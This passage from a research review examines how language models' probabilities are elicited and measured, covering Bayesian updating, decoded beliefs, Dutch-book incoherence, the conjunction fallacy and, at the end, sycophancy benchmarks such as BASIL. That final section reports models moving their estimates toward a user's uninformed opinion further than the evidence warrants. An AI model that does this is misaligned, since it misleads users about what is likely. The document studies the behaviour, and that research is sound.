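They treat the settled distribution as a true belief that the model cannot access at the start. Their accuracy figures for Llama 3.1 8B make this interpretation hard to accept.

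| Question set | Plain question | Long run of answers | Long run after five supplied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0 | 50.0 | 78.0 |
| AI2-ARC | 80.5 | 62.6 | 80.7 |
| TinyMMLU | 61.2 | 46.0 | 61.2 |

Asking for a long run of answers probably changes what is being measured. If the settled distribution were the model's true belief, the model would give the right answer far more often than it believes it. The prompt's example of the format, a mixed string of letters, may encourage varied answers, although Kim and colleagues report that the models used it only as a guide to layout.

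The absence of drift is also a weak standard, since a model that always gave every option the same probability would meet it. The test also gives the model no outside evidence, so it cannot show whether the model would respond correctly to such evidence.

### Beliefs decoded from activations

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses games in which the correct update is known. In one, the model repeatedly chooses between actions A and B against an opponent who is one of two types. The prompt might say that the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each time the opponent plays A, the log odds of the second type should rise by ln(0.63/0.28), or 0.81, and each time the opponent plays B, they should fall by 0.67. These amounts are the same in every round.

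Sobotka and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B at the last token before the model chose its action. They then trained a linear decoder, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into probabilities, to predict the opponent's true type. They used 65% of the games for training and a separate 20% for the final test. Their "internal belief" is therefore the most accurate estimate that a linear decoder can recover, which may not be what guides the model's choice.

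The researchers compared these internal beliefs with "verbal" ones. In the tests of updating, they measured the verbal beliefs by asking the model which type it faced and normalising the probabilities of the possible answer tokens, not by asking it to state probabilities. In this report's terms, they compared decoded activations with logit-based credences.

In early rounds, the decoded beliefs had a much higher BCC than the logit-based ones, but both then declined. By round 10, the BCC of the decoded beliefs had fallen below half its initial value. In two more complex games, a form of poker and a word game called The Chameleon, it did so by the third turn. For Llama in the two-action game, the slope started near 1 and later fell below 1, meaning the updates had become too small.

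A decoder trained on the truth might do the Bayesian reasoning itself. If the two types used the same strategies in every game, each A would add a fixed amount to the log odds and each B would subtract another, so a linear decoder could produce perfect updates from activations that stored only the list of actions. But the strategies vary between games, so these amounts vary too, and a linear decoder cannot multiply the count of actions by an amount that changes.

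Sobotka and colleagues checked this by training a linear predictor on the raw game information instead of the activations. This predictor identified the opponent's type no better than chance, while the decoder trained on activations did well above chance. Llama must therefore have combined the actions with the stated strategies before the decoder read its activations. The check did not cover poker, where a large bet may indicate a high card in every game, a rule that a linear decoder could learn itself.

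The decoder, rather than the model, may still determine the size of the updates. It was trained with the log score, which rewards the best estimate that the activations allow. If the model underweighted the evidence, the decoder would have learned to scale up the updates to compensate. The early slope near 1 therefore shows that the activations contain the evidence, but not that the model weights it correctly.

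The later decline could come partly from probabilities near 0 or 1. If the two types play A with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, eight As and two Bs bring the odds to 4,096 to 1, a probability of 0.9998. One more A should raise it to 0.99994. This update is as large in log odds as the first one, but a decoder fitted to a few thousand games can hardly learn to tell the two probabilities apart. In poker and The Chameleon, the expected updates came from a language model's own probabilities for each action or word, and errors in those would lower the BCC as well.

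Sobotka and colleagues also found the decline in two closed reasoning models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although these deteriorated more slowly. They had no access to these models' activations, so they measured the decline without decoding beliefs from them.

### Stated numbers and the ceiling

The ends of the scale cause more trouble when a model states its probability. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.80 in a claim but states 100%. Evidence that is five times as likely if the claim is true should raise the credence to 0.95, but the stated number cannot go any higher. Equally strong evidence against the claim should lower the credence to 0.44, and the stated number can fall. A model that responds equally to both would therefore appear to respond only to the evidence against the claim.

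Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether a different request would avoid such extreme answers. Each item has a short description of a scene, a statement about it, a new sentence that supports the statement and another that opposes it. For example, it has probably rained if people are carrying umbrellas over wet ground, but rain is less probable if a water-splashing festival is taking place nearby. In separate calls, Jhang asked for the probability of the statement with no new sentence, with the supporting one and with the opposing one. The model gave either a single estimate or five estimates with weights, which Jhang combined into a weighted average.

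The study covers 15 configurations, each a model run in a particular way. Asking for five estimates reduced the share of extreme answers (at most 5% or at least 95%) in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. The table shows five of the 15 configurations. Movement is the average change in the expected direction, in percentage points.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Change in movement with five |
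|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | −13.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | −7.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | −2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | −2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | +0.5 |

Of the 15 changes, OLMo 2's is the largest and Claude Sonnet 5.5's is the smallest, too small to distinguish from zero. Using five estimates removed about two thirds of the measured movement for OLMo 2.

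The measure of movement partly avoids the ceiling. With $p_0$ for the first probability, $p_S$ for the one after the supporting sentence and $p_W$ for the one after the opposing sentence, it is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_S - p_0) + (p_0 - p_W)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_S - p_W)$$

The first probability cancels out, so a model that starts at 100% doesn't distort the average. But $p_S$ can still reach the top of the scale. This ceiling also affects any analysis that treats supporting and opposing sentences separately. OLMo 2 moved up by 14.4 points after supporting sentences and down by 25.6 after opposing ones. The ceiling could explain the smaller upward move, but the opposing sentences may also have been stronger.

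Taking five estimates instead of one made unchanged answers rare, but it did not reveal many correct updates that single estimates had hidden. For Qwen3 8B, the share of supporting sentences that left the answer exactly the same fell from 22.9% to 4.6%, but the share that moved it the wrong way rose from 14% to 34%. Across both kinds of sentence, the proportion of correct moves stayed at 65.8%.

Noise probably explains much of the new movement. When Jhang gave Qwen3 8B the same prompt twice, its single estimates differed by 9.6 points on average and its weighted averages by 7.7. A model that tends to give round numbers will often give exactly the same estimate twice, but a weighted average of five numbers will rarely be identical, so small random differences get counted as updates. The larger models gained more, with GPT-6.1 Sol's proportion of correct moves rising from 82.5% to 87.1%.

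The result also depends on how the researcher combines the five estimates. Compared with asking for a single estimate, movement for Gemma 4 31B was 2.9 points lower with the weighted average, 7.0 points lower with a plain average, and 0.6 points higher with only the highest-weighted estimate. All three figures come from the same replies. If some of the lower-weighted estimates hardly respond to the evidence, an average that includes them moves less than the highest-weighted estimate does.

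The form of the request affected the small models more than a real change in the evidence did. When Jhang introduced the new sentence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as fact, movement fell by 4.8 points for OLMo 2 and 2.0 for Qwen3 8B, much less than it fell with the switch to five estimates. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the hearsay wording reduced movement more than the switch to five estimates did, by 5.4 points compared with 2.5.

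These results can't show that a model updates too much or too little, and Jhang doesn't claim that they do. The people who wrote and checked the sentences recorded only which direction each one should move the probability. When Qwen3 8B's movement drops from 18.6 to 10.7 points, the new format may have corrected an over-reaction or weakened a correct reaction. The number of points alone can't distinguish the two, because the correct movement depends on the starting probability. Evidence that is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false should raise a probability of 0.50 by 25 points, but a probability of 0.90 by only about 6.

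### Which differences come from the reading

When the model and questions stay the same within a study, differences in the results come from the method of reading the probability or the prompt that method requires. Examples are the loss of movement in the probabilities when the model gives five estimates, its lower accuracy when it gives many answers in a row, and the early advantage of decoded beliefs over token probabilities. Only the comparison of ways to combine five estimates fully isolates the reading method, because the model's text is identical. In the other cases, the new prompt may have changed the model's credence as well as the measurement, or the decoder may have drawn better conclusions from the evidence than the model did.

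Comparisons between the studies are much less informative. Imran and colleagues found slopes below one half, while Sobotka and colleagues found an early slope near 1. But the first study used pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters and took the likelihoods from the probabilities of whole sentences. The slope near 1 came from an instruction-tuned model with 70 billion parameters, a prompt that stated the likelihoods, and a decoder trained on the right answers. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The finding that coherence rises with model size comes from token probabilities before instruction tuning, and later training can change those probabilities a great deal, as Kadavath and colleagues saw with calibration. So it gives little reason to expect larger chat models to state more coherent numbers.

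The difference in tasks is enough to explain why the two studies that followed beliefs over many steps also seem to disagree. In one, beliefs drifted at first and then stabilized, but the models were rereading their own answers and received no new information. In the other, models updated well at first and poorly later. They received a new observation in every round, so a belief that stopped changing was a failure to update.

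## Incoherence and the conjunction fallacy when questions are asked separately or together

The rules of probability also constrain the credences one can hold in related events at one time. A researcher can ask a model about these events in separate conversations, where it cannot see its other answers, or in a single prompt, and this choice greatly affects how coherent the model looks.

### Betting against a model's probabilities

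*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence as the profit from betting against a model. Each probability the model states is treated as the price at which anyone may buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. For example, given the earlier readings of 0.7 for an even number of stars and 0.4 for an odd number, a trader can sell both tickets for a total of 1.1 and pay out exactly 1, for a certain profit of 0.1.

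The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists if and only if the probabilities are incoherent. If the prices match some probability distribution, no Dutch book exists, because every set of bets has an expected profit of zero under that distribution and so cannot make money in every outcome.

The arbitrage profit is the largest gain that a trader can guarantee per unit staked:

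$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_{\omega}\; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{i\omega} - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $b_i$ is the stake on it, which is negative when the trader sells. $M_{i\omega}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $\omega$ and 0 if it doesn't. The same number measures the distance to coherence, because it is the smallest $\ell$ for which moving each probability by at most $\ell$ can make the set coherent.

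In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock falling by up to one standard deviation the next day, 0.3833 to it rising by less than one, and 0.8167 to either. The first two probabilities sum to only 0.7833. A trader buys a third of a ticket on each of the two outcomes, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on either happening for 0.2722. The payouts cancel, which leaves a certain profit of 0.0111.

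For their main test, the researchers drew 100 combinations of a stock and a date. They showed each model the stock's last 60 daily returns and divided the next day's return into four bins, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain ones. They asked each question in a separate session. The probabilities given by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, allowed an average profit of 0.002, about 40 times the most that rounding could produce.

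Across 15 models, the average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation of 0.91).

### The same events under different requests

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the request for GPT-OSS-120B while keeping the 14 events the same.

| Change to the request | Effect on arbitrage profit |
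|---|---|
| All 14 events in one query | Falls to about the level of rounding error |
| An event and its complement in one query | Falls |
| Two events in one query, neither containing the other | Rises |
| Share of past returns in each bin added | Falls |
| Instruction to count past returns in each bin, then adjust | Rises |
| Company name added | Rises slightly |
| Company name and a news headline added | Rises |
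| Irrelevant note from the user added | Usually rises, by up to about ten times |
| Average of up to five answers | Falls slightly |

Averaging helped little because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, so random variation was not the main cause of this model's incoherence.

The irrelevant notes included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Among the most damaging was a user's uninformed gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A small shift towards that figure would be enough to cause the damage. If such a note moved every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70, the probabilities of the four bins, which summed to 1 before, would sum to 0.9 + 4 × 0.07 = 1.18. A trader who sold a quarter of a ticket on each bin would gain 0.045, more than 20 times the average profit without a note.

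All 15 models answered one question at a time, but only GPT-OSS-120B also answered the other versions. Andrews and Sarkar therefore caution that they have not shown the models' ranking would hold under other protocols. Mistral Small 3.2 might look far more coherent if it were asked about all 14 events at once.

Adding events to a set can raise the profit but never lower it. Among sets with the same number of events, the profit was higher when the events had closer logical ties. Profits from different sets of events are therefore not comparable.

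### How a distorted scale imitates incoherence

As the earlier measurement equation showed, a method's offset and slope can make coherent credences look incoherent, and a trader can profit from the distortion. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.1 in each of two events that cannot both happen, and 0.2 that one or the other will happen. Suppose the method pulls readings towards 0.5, so that it reports a credence of $c$ as $0.25 + 0.5c$.

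| Event | Credence | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| First event | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Second event | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Either event | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Neither event | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The answers pass the complement test, since 0.35 and 0.65 sum to 1, but they fail additivity, because the parts sum to 0.60 and the whole is 0.35. A trader can sell a third of a ticket on each part, buy a third of a ticket on the whole, and gain 0.083. The model on the losing side of this trade has perfectly coherent credences, yet the trader's gain is 40 times the average profit against GPT-OSS-120B.

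On any scale of this kind, the readings of two mutually exclusive parts add up to more than the reading of the whole, and the difference equals the offset. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, the parts added up to 0.033 less than the whole. Squeezing cannot explain this shortfall, which would require a negative offset, as on a scale stretched away from the middle.

GPT-5 passes the complement test. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* compares the probabilities that people and GPT-5 gave for Donald Trump and Joe Biden each winning a given American state. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.248 for people and 0.00004 for GPT-5. This result rules out many distortions, but not one that is symmetrical around 0.5, which can leave the sum at 1.

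### The conjunction fallacy

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

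Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that people often take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", which would make "feminist bank teller" a sensible answer to the question as they understand it. Far fewer people make the mistake when researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. This wording avoids the ambiguous word, but it also puts two counts of the same 100 women side by side, which makes it easier to notice that one group contains the other.

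Other psychologists explain incoherent judgments by noise. In the account that Fintan Costello and Paul Watts published in 2014, people estimate a probability by recalling examples and counting those in which the event happened, but they misread some of them. If the chance of misreading an example is $d$, the average estimate is

$$c(1-d) + (1-c)d = d + (1-2d)\,c$$

With $d = 0.25$, this is exactly the squeezed scale above.

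In the Bayesian sampler, which Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed in 2020, people read their examples correctly. They draw only a few, however, and combine them with a prior expectation that leans towards the middle. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, give the average estimate for $N$ examples and a prior of strength $\beta$ as

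$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,c + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

Two examples and a prior of strength 1 again give $0.25 + 0.5c$. On both accounts, incoherent answers come from coherent underlying probabilities.

Compressing the probability scale keeps probabilities in order, so it cannot produce the conjunction fallacy on average, but single answers can still come out in the wrong order. For example, a person might have a credence of 0.10 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.09 that she is a feminist bank teller. If this person draws two examples for each question, the estimate is 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, depending on whether none, one or both of the examples fit. The conjunction then gets the higher estimate about 14% of the time.

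Independent noise of the same kind on both judgments cannot make the wrong order more common than the right one, so it does not explain why the wrong order occurs 85% of the time. People may also draw fewer examples for longer descriptions. If they draw only one for the conjunction, its average estimate rises to 0.36, above the 0.30 for the single event.

A language model's answer to the Linda problem may reveal little about its rationality, because the problem is famous. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a test of Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials of the original task and wrongly in all 500 trials of an edited version with the same logical structure. A likely explanation is that Jev was trained on discussions of the original.

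### Probability identities in language models

Zhu and Griffiths tested for the pattern that squeezing would produce. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025, with a separate question for each event and combination. They then combined the answers using identities, which are sums that equal zero for any coherent set of probabilities. The table shows the results that two kinds of distorted answer would produce.

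| Identity | Surplus of positive terms | Squeezed scale | Every answer 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| P(A and B) + P(A but not B) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

All four models followed this pattern, as people do. Identities with equal numbers of positive and negative terms had values near zero, and the values of the others increased with the surplus of positive terms. The deviations were smaller in larger models.

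Zhu and Griffiths favour the Bayesian sampler explanation because they see a parallel between predicting the next word and Bayesian inference. They acknowledge that the answers do not distinguish it from the account based on misreading. A model that had no credences but tended to write numbers near 0.5 would also produce the same pattern (last column of the table), so the identities cannot show that coherent credences underlie the answers.

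### What a fixed scale cannot explain

If a fixed scale converted a model's credences into the measured probabilities, two descriptions of the same event would always get the same probability. Li, He and Li (2026) tested this in *Beyond Calibration* on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. They asked whether the label was "not X" and whether it was "either Y or Z", which are equivalent. Jev's probability was 0.050 lower on average for the second wording, and the token-based probability of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, was 0.063 lower. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from the wording.

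Li and colleagues also show that the method of reading probabilities can reverse the direction of a bias. They asked Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of questions about whether a label applied and whether it did not. On average, the two token-based probabilities summed to 0.264 less than 1, while the two stated probabilities summed to 0.054 more than 1. The model seems to reject both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs when judged by its token probabilities, and to accept both in 47 when judged by its stated ones. A researcher would therefore conclude that the model leans towards "no" from the token probabilities alone, but towards "yes" from the stated probabilities alone.

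Pretraining alone can lead a model to give the same claim different probabilities in different contexts. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) imagines a body of text by two authors who write equally often, one asserting a claim and the other denying it. Suppose the one who asserts it wrote 70% of the formal passages and 30% of the informal ones. A perfect predictor of text gives the claim 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one. Both predict the text correctly, but if they are treated as credences in the claim, a trader can buy a bet on it at 0.3 and sell the same bet at 0.7. In tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found that answers in a single question format were nearly coherent, while bets across formats and negations guaranteed a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

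In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) examined how such inconsistency affects simulations of public opinion. Each agent is a model that reads its own previous probability for a claim and its neighbours' probabilities, then writes a new one. Imel and Qi replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability $p$ with $1-p$, so the answers to the original and reversed requests should sum to 1. On 2,304 requests from a running simulation, Qwen3 4B's answers summed to 1.18 on average. When the model was shown its source text again, the average fell to 0.89, so a constant offset cannot explain both results.

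In a controlled test with three small models, the discrepancy was two to ten times larger than the effect of a simple paraphrase. It also occurred when both claims were positive statements, such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue", so difficulty with the word "not" cannot fully explain it. Repeated sampling did not remove it either. When Llama 3.2 3B was shown evidence, averaging 80 answers to each question lowered the discrepancy only from 0.184 to 0.168.

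Imel and Qi repaired the answers by averaging each probability with one minus the probability the model gave the opposite outcome. If a model gives 0.7 to red and 0.5 to blue, the repaired probability of red is (0.7 + (1 − 0.5))/2 = 0.6, and that of blue is 0.4. The repaired probabilities always sum to 1, and for a fixed pair of answers, the repair cannot worsen the Brier score averaged over the two wordings. But when the repaired probabilities were fed back into the simulation, the final score beat the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models.

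### Calibration and coherence

A calibrated set of readings can be incoherent. A model that reports 0.6 for every answer, as in the earlier example of perfect calibration, would give 0.6 to each of two mutually exclusive answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses a similar example to argue for a wider set of tests, called CoherenceBench in a workshop version of the paper.

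One test uses two-step questions, such as which company made a film and then who founded that company. Answering the full question requires knowing the second step, so a model given the first answer should be at least as confident in the second step as in the full question. Matta and colleagues measured a Qwen reasoning model's confidence by agreement among 16 samples and found that it was more confident in the full question in 31% of cases.

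Stated and token-based confidence broke this rule much less often, but mainly because almost all the values were close to 1. Matta and colleagues also added up the values across the different answers the model had given to the same question. These sums should have been 1, but they were off by an average of 5.1 for stated confidence and 4.1 for token-based confidence.

Matta and colleagues attribute the 31% to the model. Their own framework is more cautious, because under it sampling may not reflect credence. A result can be attributed to the model's beliefs only when the measure is stable under rewording, and agreement among samples shifted by an average of 0.163 between paraphrases. Chance could also have contributed a great deal. If a model would give its usual answer 80% of the time to both questions, the full question would still show higher agreement in about 41% of comparisons based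 on 16 samples each.

They also describe the incoherent measures as appearing well calibrated, but the calibration errors in their main test were 0.25 for agreement, 0.70 for token-based confidence and 0.78 for stated confidence. Another result better supports their claim that calibration and coherence are separate, because changes that reduced calibration error left the violations unchanged.

Developers can train a model directly for coherence. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, the same team penalised a model for allowing Dutch books, which made it more coherent than training on a Brier score did. Dragonevskiy found that when training penalised only incoherence, half the runs ended in uninformative answers. Adding a term for calibration solved this problem.

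### Separate and joint questions

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested models on new characters in the style of Linda. One of them, Tomasz, spends his weekends hiking with a field guide and writes down every bird he sees. The models estimated how likely he was to belong to a birdwatching club, to drive a long-haul truck, to do both, and to do at least one. Jhang compared the estimates models gave in four separate calls with those they gave in a single call.

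Jhang subtracted the probability of the less likely statement alone (the truck) from the probability of both statements together. This difference was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher in separate calls than in joint ones for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort. All four effects were smaller than the 5 points that Jhang chose in advance as the smallest difference of interest.

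Even when Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini at the higher setting answered in separate calls, the average probability they gave to both statements being true was lower than the one they gave to the less likely statement. Asking the questions together only widened this gap, so the result does not mean that these models commit the conjunction fallacy when they answer separately.

Another of Jhang's experiments used problems with three options. Exactly one option was true, and the correct probability of each was known. Four other models gave probabilities in either one call or three, and Jhang then rescaled each set to sum to 100%. Errors are in percentage points.

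| Request | Average sum before rescaling | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, with an instruction to sum to 100% | 102.6% | 9.05 | 8.67 |
| One call, without the instruction | 101.1% | 7.63 | 7.40 |
| Separate calls | 100.3% | 8.44 | 6.96 |

After rescaling, separate answers were at least as accurate as joint ones. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the gap between the first and last rows is too large for that. Telling the models to follow a rule of probability made their answers less accurate and did not make them follow the rule better.

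Asking for several estimates at once can also change them. The same four models worked on problems about base rates (how common something is before any evidence) and problems that described the same facts as either success rates or failure rates. They either gave a single answer, did brief arithmetic before answering, or gave several estimates with or without weights.

| Request | Error, base rates | Error, framing | Gap between the two framings |
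|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Brief arithmetic first | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Adding a request for weights raised the three figures by 2.8, 2.1 and 3.9 points. Using the weights instead of ignoring them changed Jhang's results by less than 0.1 points, so the harm came from the request rather than the averaging. Weighted estimates were worse than single answers on base rates and better on framing, though most of the framing improvement came from one model, Gemma 4 26B.

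### Probabilities recovered from embeddings

Researchers can also look for coherent probabilities inside a model. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B about dice, for example the chance of rolling a 5 and the chance of rolling anything else. They recorded each question's embedding, the list of numbers in the model's final layer after it reads the last token.

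They then trained a small network to compress each embedding into ten numbers and rebuild it. The network also had to produce the embedding of the complementary question from the same ten numbers with the sign of the first flipped. The first number therefore came to encode what distinguishes an event from its complement. Zhu and colleagues interpreted it as the log odds of the event, so that flipping its sign turns a probability of $p$ into $1-p$. Training used neither the true probabilities nor the model's stated ones. The table gives results for 480 new events.

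| Reading | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Correlation with the truth | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign flip | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |

The recovered probabilities are much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. Dividing each stated probability by the sum of its pair has the same effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model may lose critical information when it writes a probability as text, but if so, we would expect the recovered probabilities to be more accurate than the stated ones.

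The method also imposes only the complement rule, which the squeezed scale satisfies. The researchers chose the scaling constant that converts log odds into probabilities, so the level of the recovered probabilities partly reflects their choice. The experiment shows that the embeddings contain information about how likely an event is, but it can't show that they contain a credence on the right scale.

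### Whether joint answers reveal a credence or construct one

GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 events together. It may have had coherent credences all along, which separate questions measured badly, or it may have settled on a few numbers while answering and worked out the rest from them. Its coherence doesn't show which explanation is right, because the probabilities of the four bins determine all 14 answers. A model could choose any four probabilities that sum to 1, add them correctly, and reduce the arbitrage profit to zero.

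Some of the evidence favours construction. Putting two loosely related events in one query made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, which should not have happened if joint questions only gave a clearer view of existing credences. Li and colleagues also sent Jev all ten questions about an item in one request, in shuffled order. Its answers changed no more than they did when the researchers repeated a request, and its average violation of the complement rule stayed at 0.064. Putting related questions in one request is evidently not enough to make answers more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B writes its answers one after another and can adjust each to the others. Jev may not work this way, but its developer has not published its design.

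It is less clear whether asking questions together improves accuracy. In Jhang's problems with three options, joint answers were no more accurate than separate ones after rescaling. Zhu and colleagues improved both accuracy and coherence on dice questions by asking about an event and its complement together, but they also let the model reason first. Reasoning lets a model calculate the right answer for dice, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had the right credence beforehand.

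A constructed answer can still be better to act on, since nobody can exploit it by betting on related events. But it isn't evidence that the model's separate answers came from coherent credences.

A researcher could test the two explanations by asking about the same event in several lists. If the model is reporting an existing credence, the event should get about the same probability in every list. If the model constructs its answers, the probability may depend on which other events are in the list, even though the probabilities within each list are coherent. The researcher could also add the note about the phone battery to the full list of 14 events. The model might give perfectly coherent probabilities that have all shifted because of the note.

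## Sycophancy scores under different ways of asking

A user's uninformed gut feeling disturbed GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities for stock returns. Giving way to a user's opinion like this is one form of sycophancy, a term with no settled meaning. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers apply it to agreeing with false claims, praising users too much and withholding corrections. Below, sycophancy means a larger shift towards the user's view than that view warrants as evidence.

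A user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.30 that a business deal will close, and the user thinks it will. If users like this one are 1.5 times as likely to expect a deal to close when it does as when it doesn't, Bayes' rule raises the credence to 0.39. A model that moves to 0.60 has moved too far: its log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, rose by 1.25 when the opinion warranted a rise of 0.41.

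A model that never changes its answer isn't ideal either. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models adopted an answer that someone else suggested. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggested answer 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source, such as a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most suggestions from credible sources, including correct ones.

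### BASIL's three conditions and two measures

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, revised in 2026, try to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to an opinion. Their models forecast how conversations would end, judged whether actions were moral, and judged whether behaviour was socially acceptable. Each question comes with a piece of evidence, for example that both sides in a negotiation are willing to compromise. The models answer it in three conditions:

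- Neutral: the prompt gives the evidence and asks for the probability of the outcome.
- Third-party opinion: a person with a common first name believes the outcome will happen because of the evidence.
- User opinion: the wording is the same, but the sentence begins "I believe".

The first measure is the change in log odds between two conditions. The total shift is the change from the neutral condition to the user-opinion condition, and the user shift is the change from the third-party condition to the user-opinion condition. The user shift is closer to the definition above because it removes the effect of hearing an opinion, whoever holds it. The match isn't perfect, since a user may know more than a stranger about the user's own negotiation.

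The second measure is how much a model's Bayesian error changes when the user gives an opinion. The model states its prior, how likely the evidence would be with and without the outcome, and its posterior. Atwell and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior implied by the first three numbers, and the Bayesian error is the root mean square difference between the implied and stated posteriors. Calculating it doesn't require correct answers, because it only compares the model's own probabilities with each other.

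The calculated posterior includes the evidence but not the user's opinion, so a model that gave a well-informed opinion the right weight could appear to make an error. Sycophancy can also reduce the measured error. If the calculated posterior is 0.60, a shift in the model's estimate from 0.50 to 0.58 reduces the error, while a shift from 0.70 to 0.78 increases it. Atwell and colleagues found that error rose in cases of the second kind, but this is necessarily true because they counted only cases in which the model's estimate was already too high and then rose further.

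### One statement, five statements or a count out of ten

Atwell and colleagues elicited probabilities in three ways. They asked the model for one probability at temperature 0, asked for it five times with random sampling, or asked how many times out of ten it would say that the outcome would happen. The table shows the shifts in log odds.

| Model | Total, one statement | Total, five statements | Total, count out of ten | User, one statement | User, five statements |
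|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | 0.505 | −0.802 | 1.163 | 0.350 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | 0.448 | 1.159 | 0.624 | 0.523 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 0.171 | 0.000 | 0.351 | 0.205 |
| Phi-4 | 0.294 | 0.407 | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.398 | 0.558 | 0.894 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.176 | 0.283 | 0.069 | 0.115 |

Measured by total shift, Mistral 7B is more sycophantic than GPT-4o-mini with one statement (0.641 against 0.398) but less sycophantic with five (0.171 against 0.558). Mistral's score with five statements is uncertain because a table in the paper's appendix gives 0.301, but it is lower than GPT-4o-mini's either way. With the count out of ten, Mistral doesn't shift, and Llama 3.2 1B shifts away from the user's view.

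The order of Mistral and GPT-4o-mini doesn't reverse for the user shift, which is larger for Mistral with one statement and with five. GPT-4o-mini reacts mainly to the presence of an opinion, whoever holds it. With one statement, a third party's opinion accounts for 0.323 of its total shift of 0.398. Across the six models, the two methods give largely the same ranking for the user shift, the extra weight a model gives the user (rank correlation 0.89), but different rankings for the total shift, how far it moves when a user gives an opinion (0.20, or 0.43 with the appendix figures).

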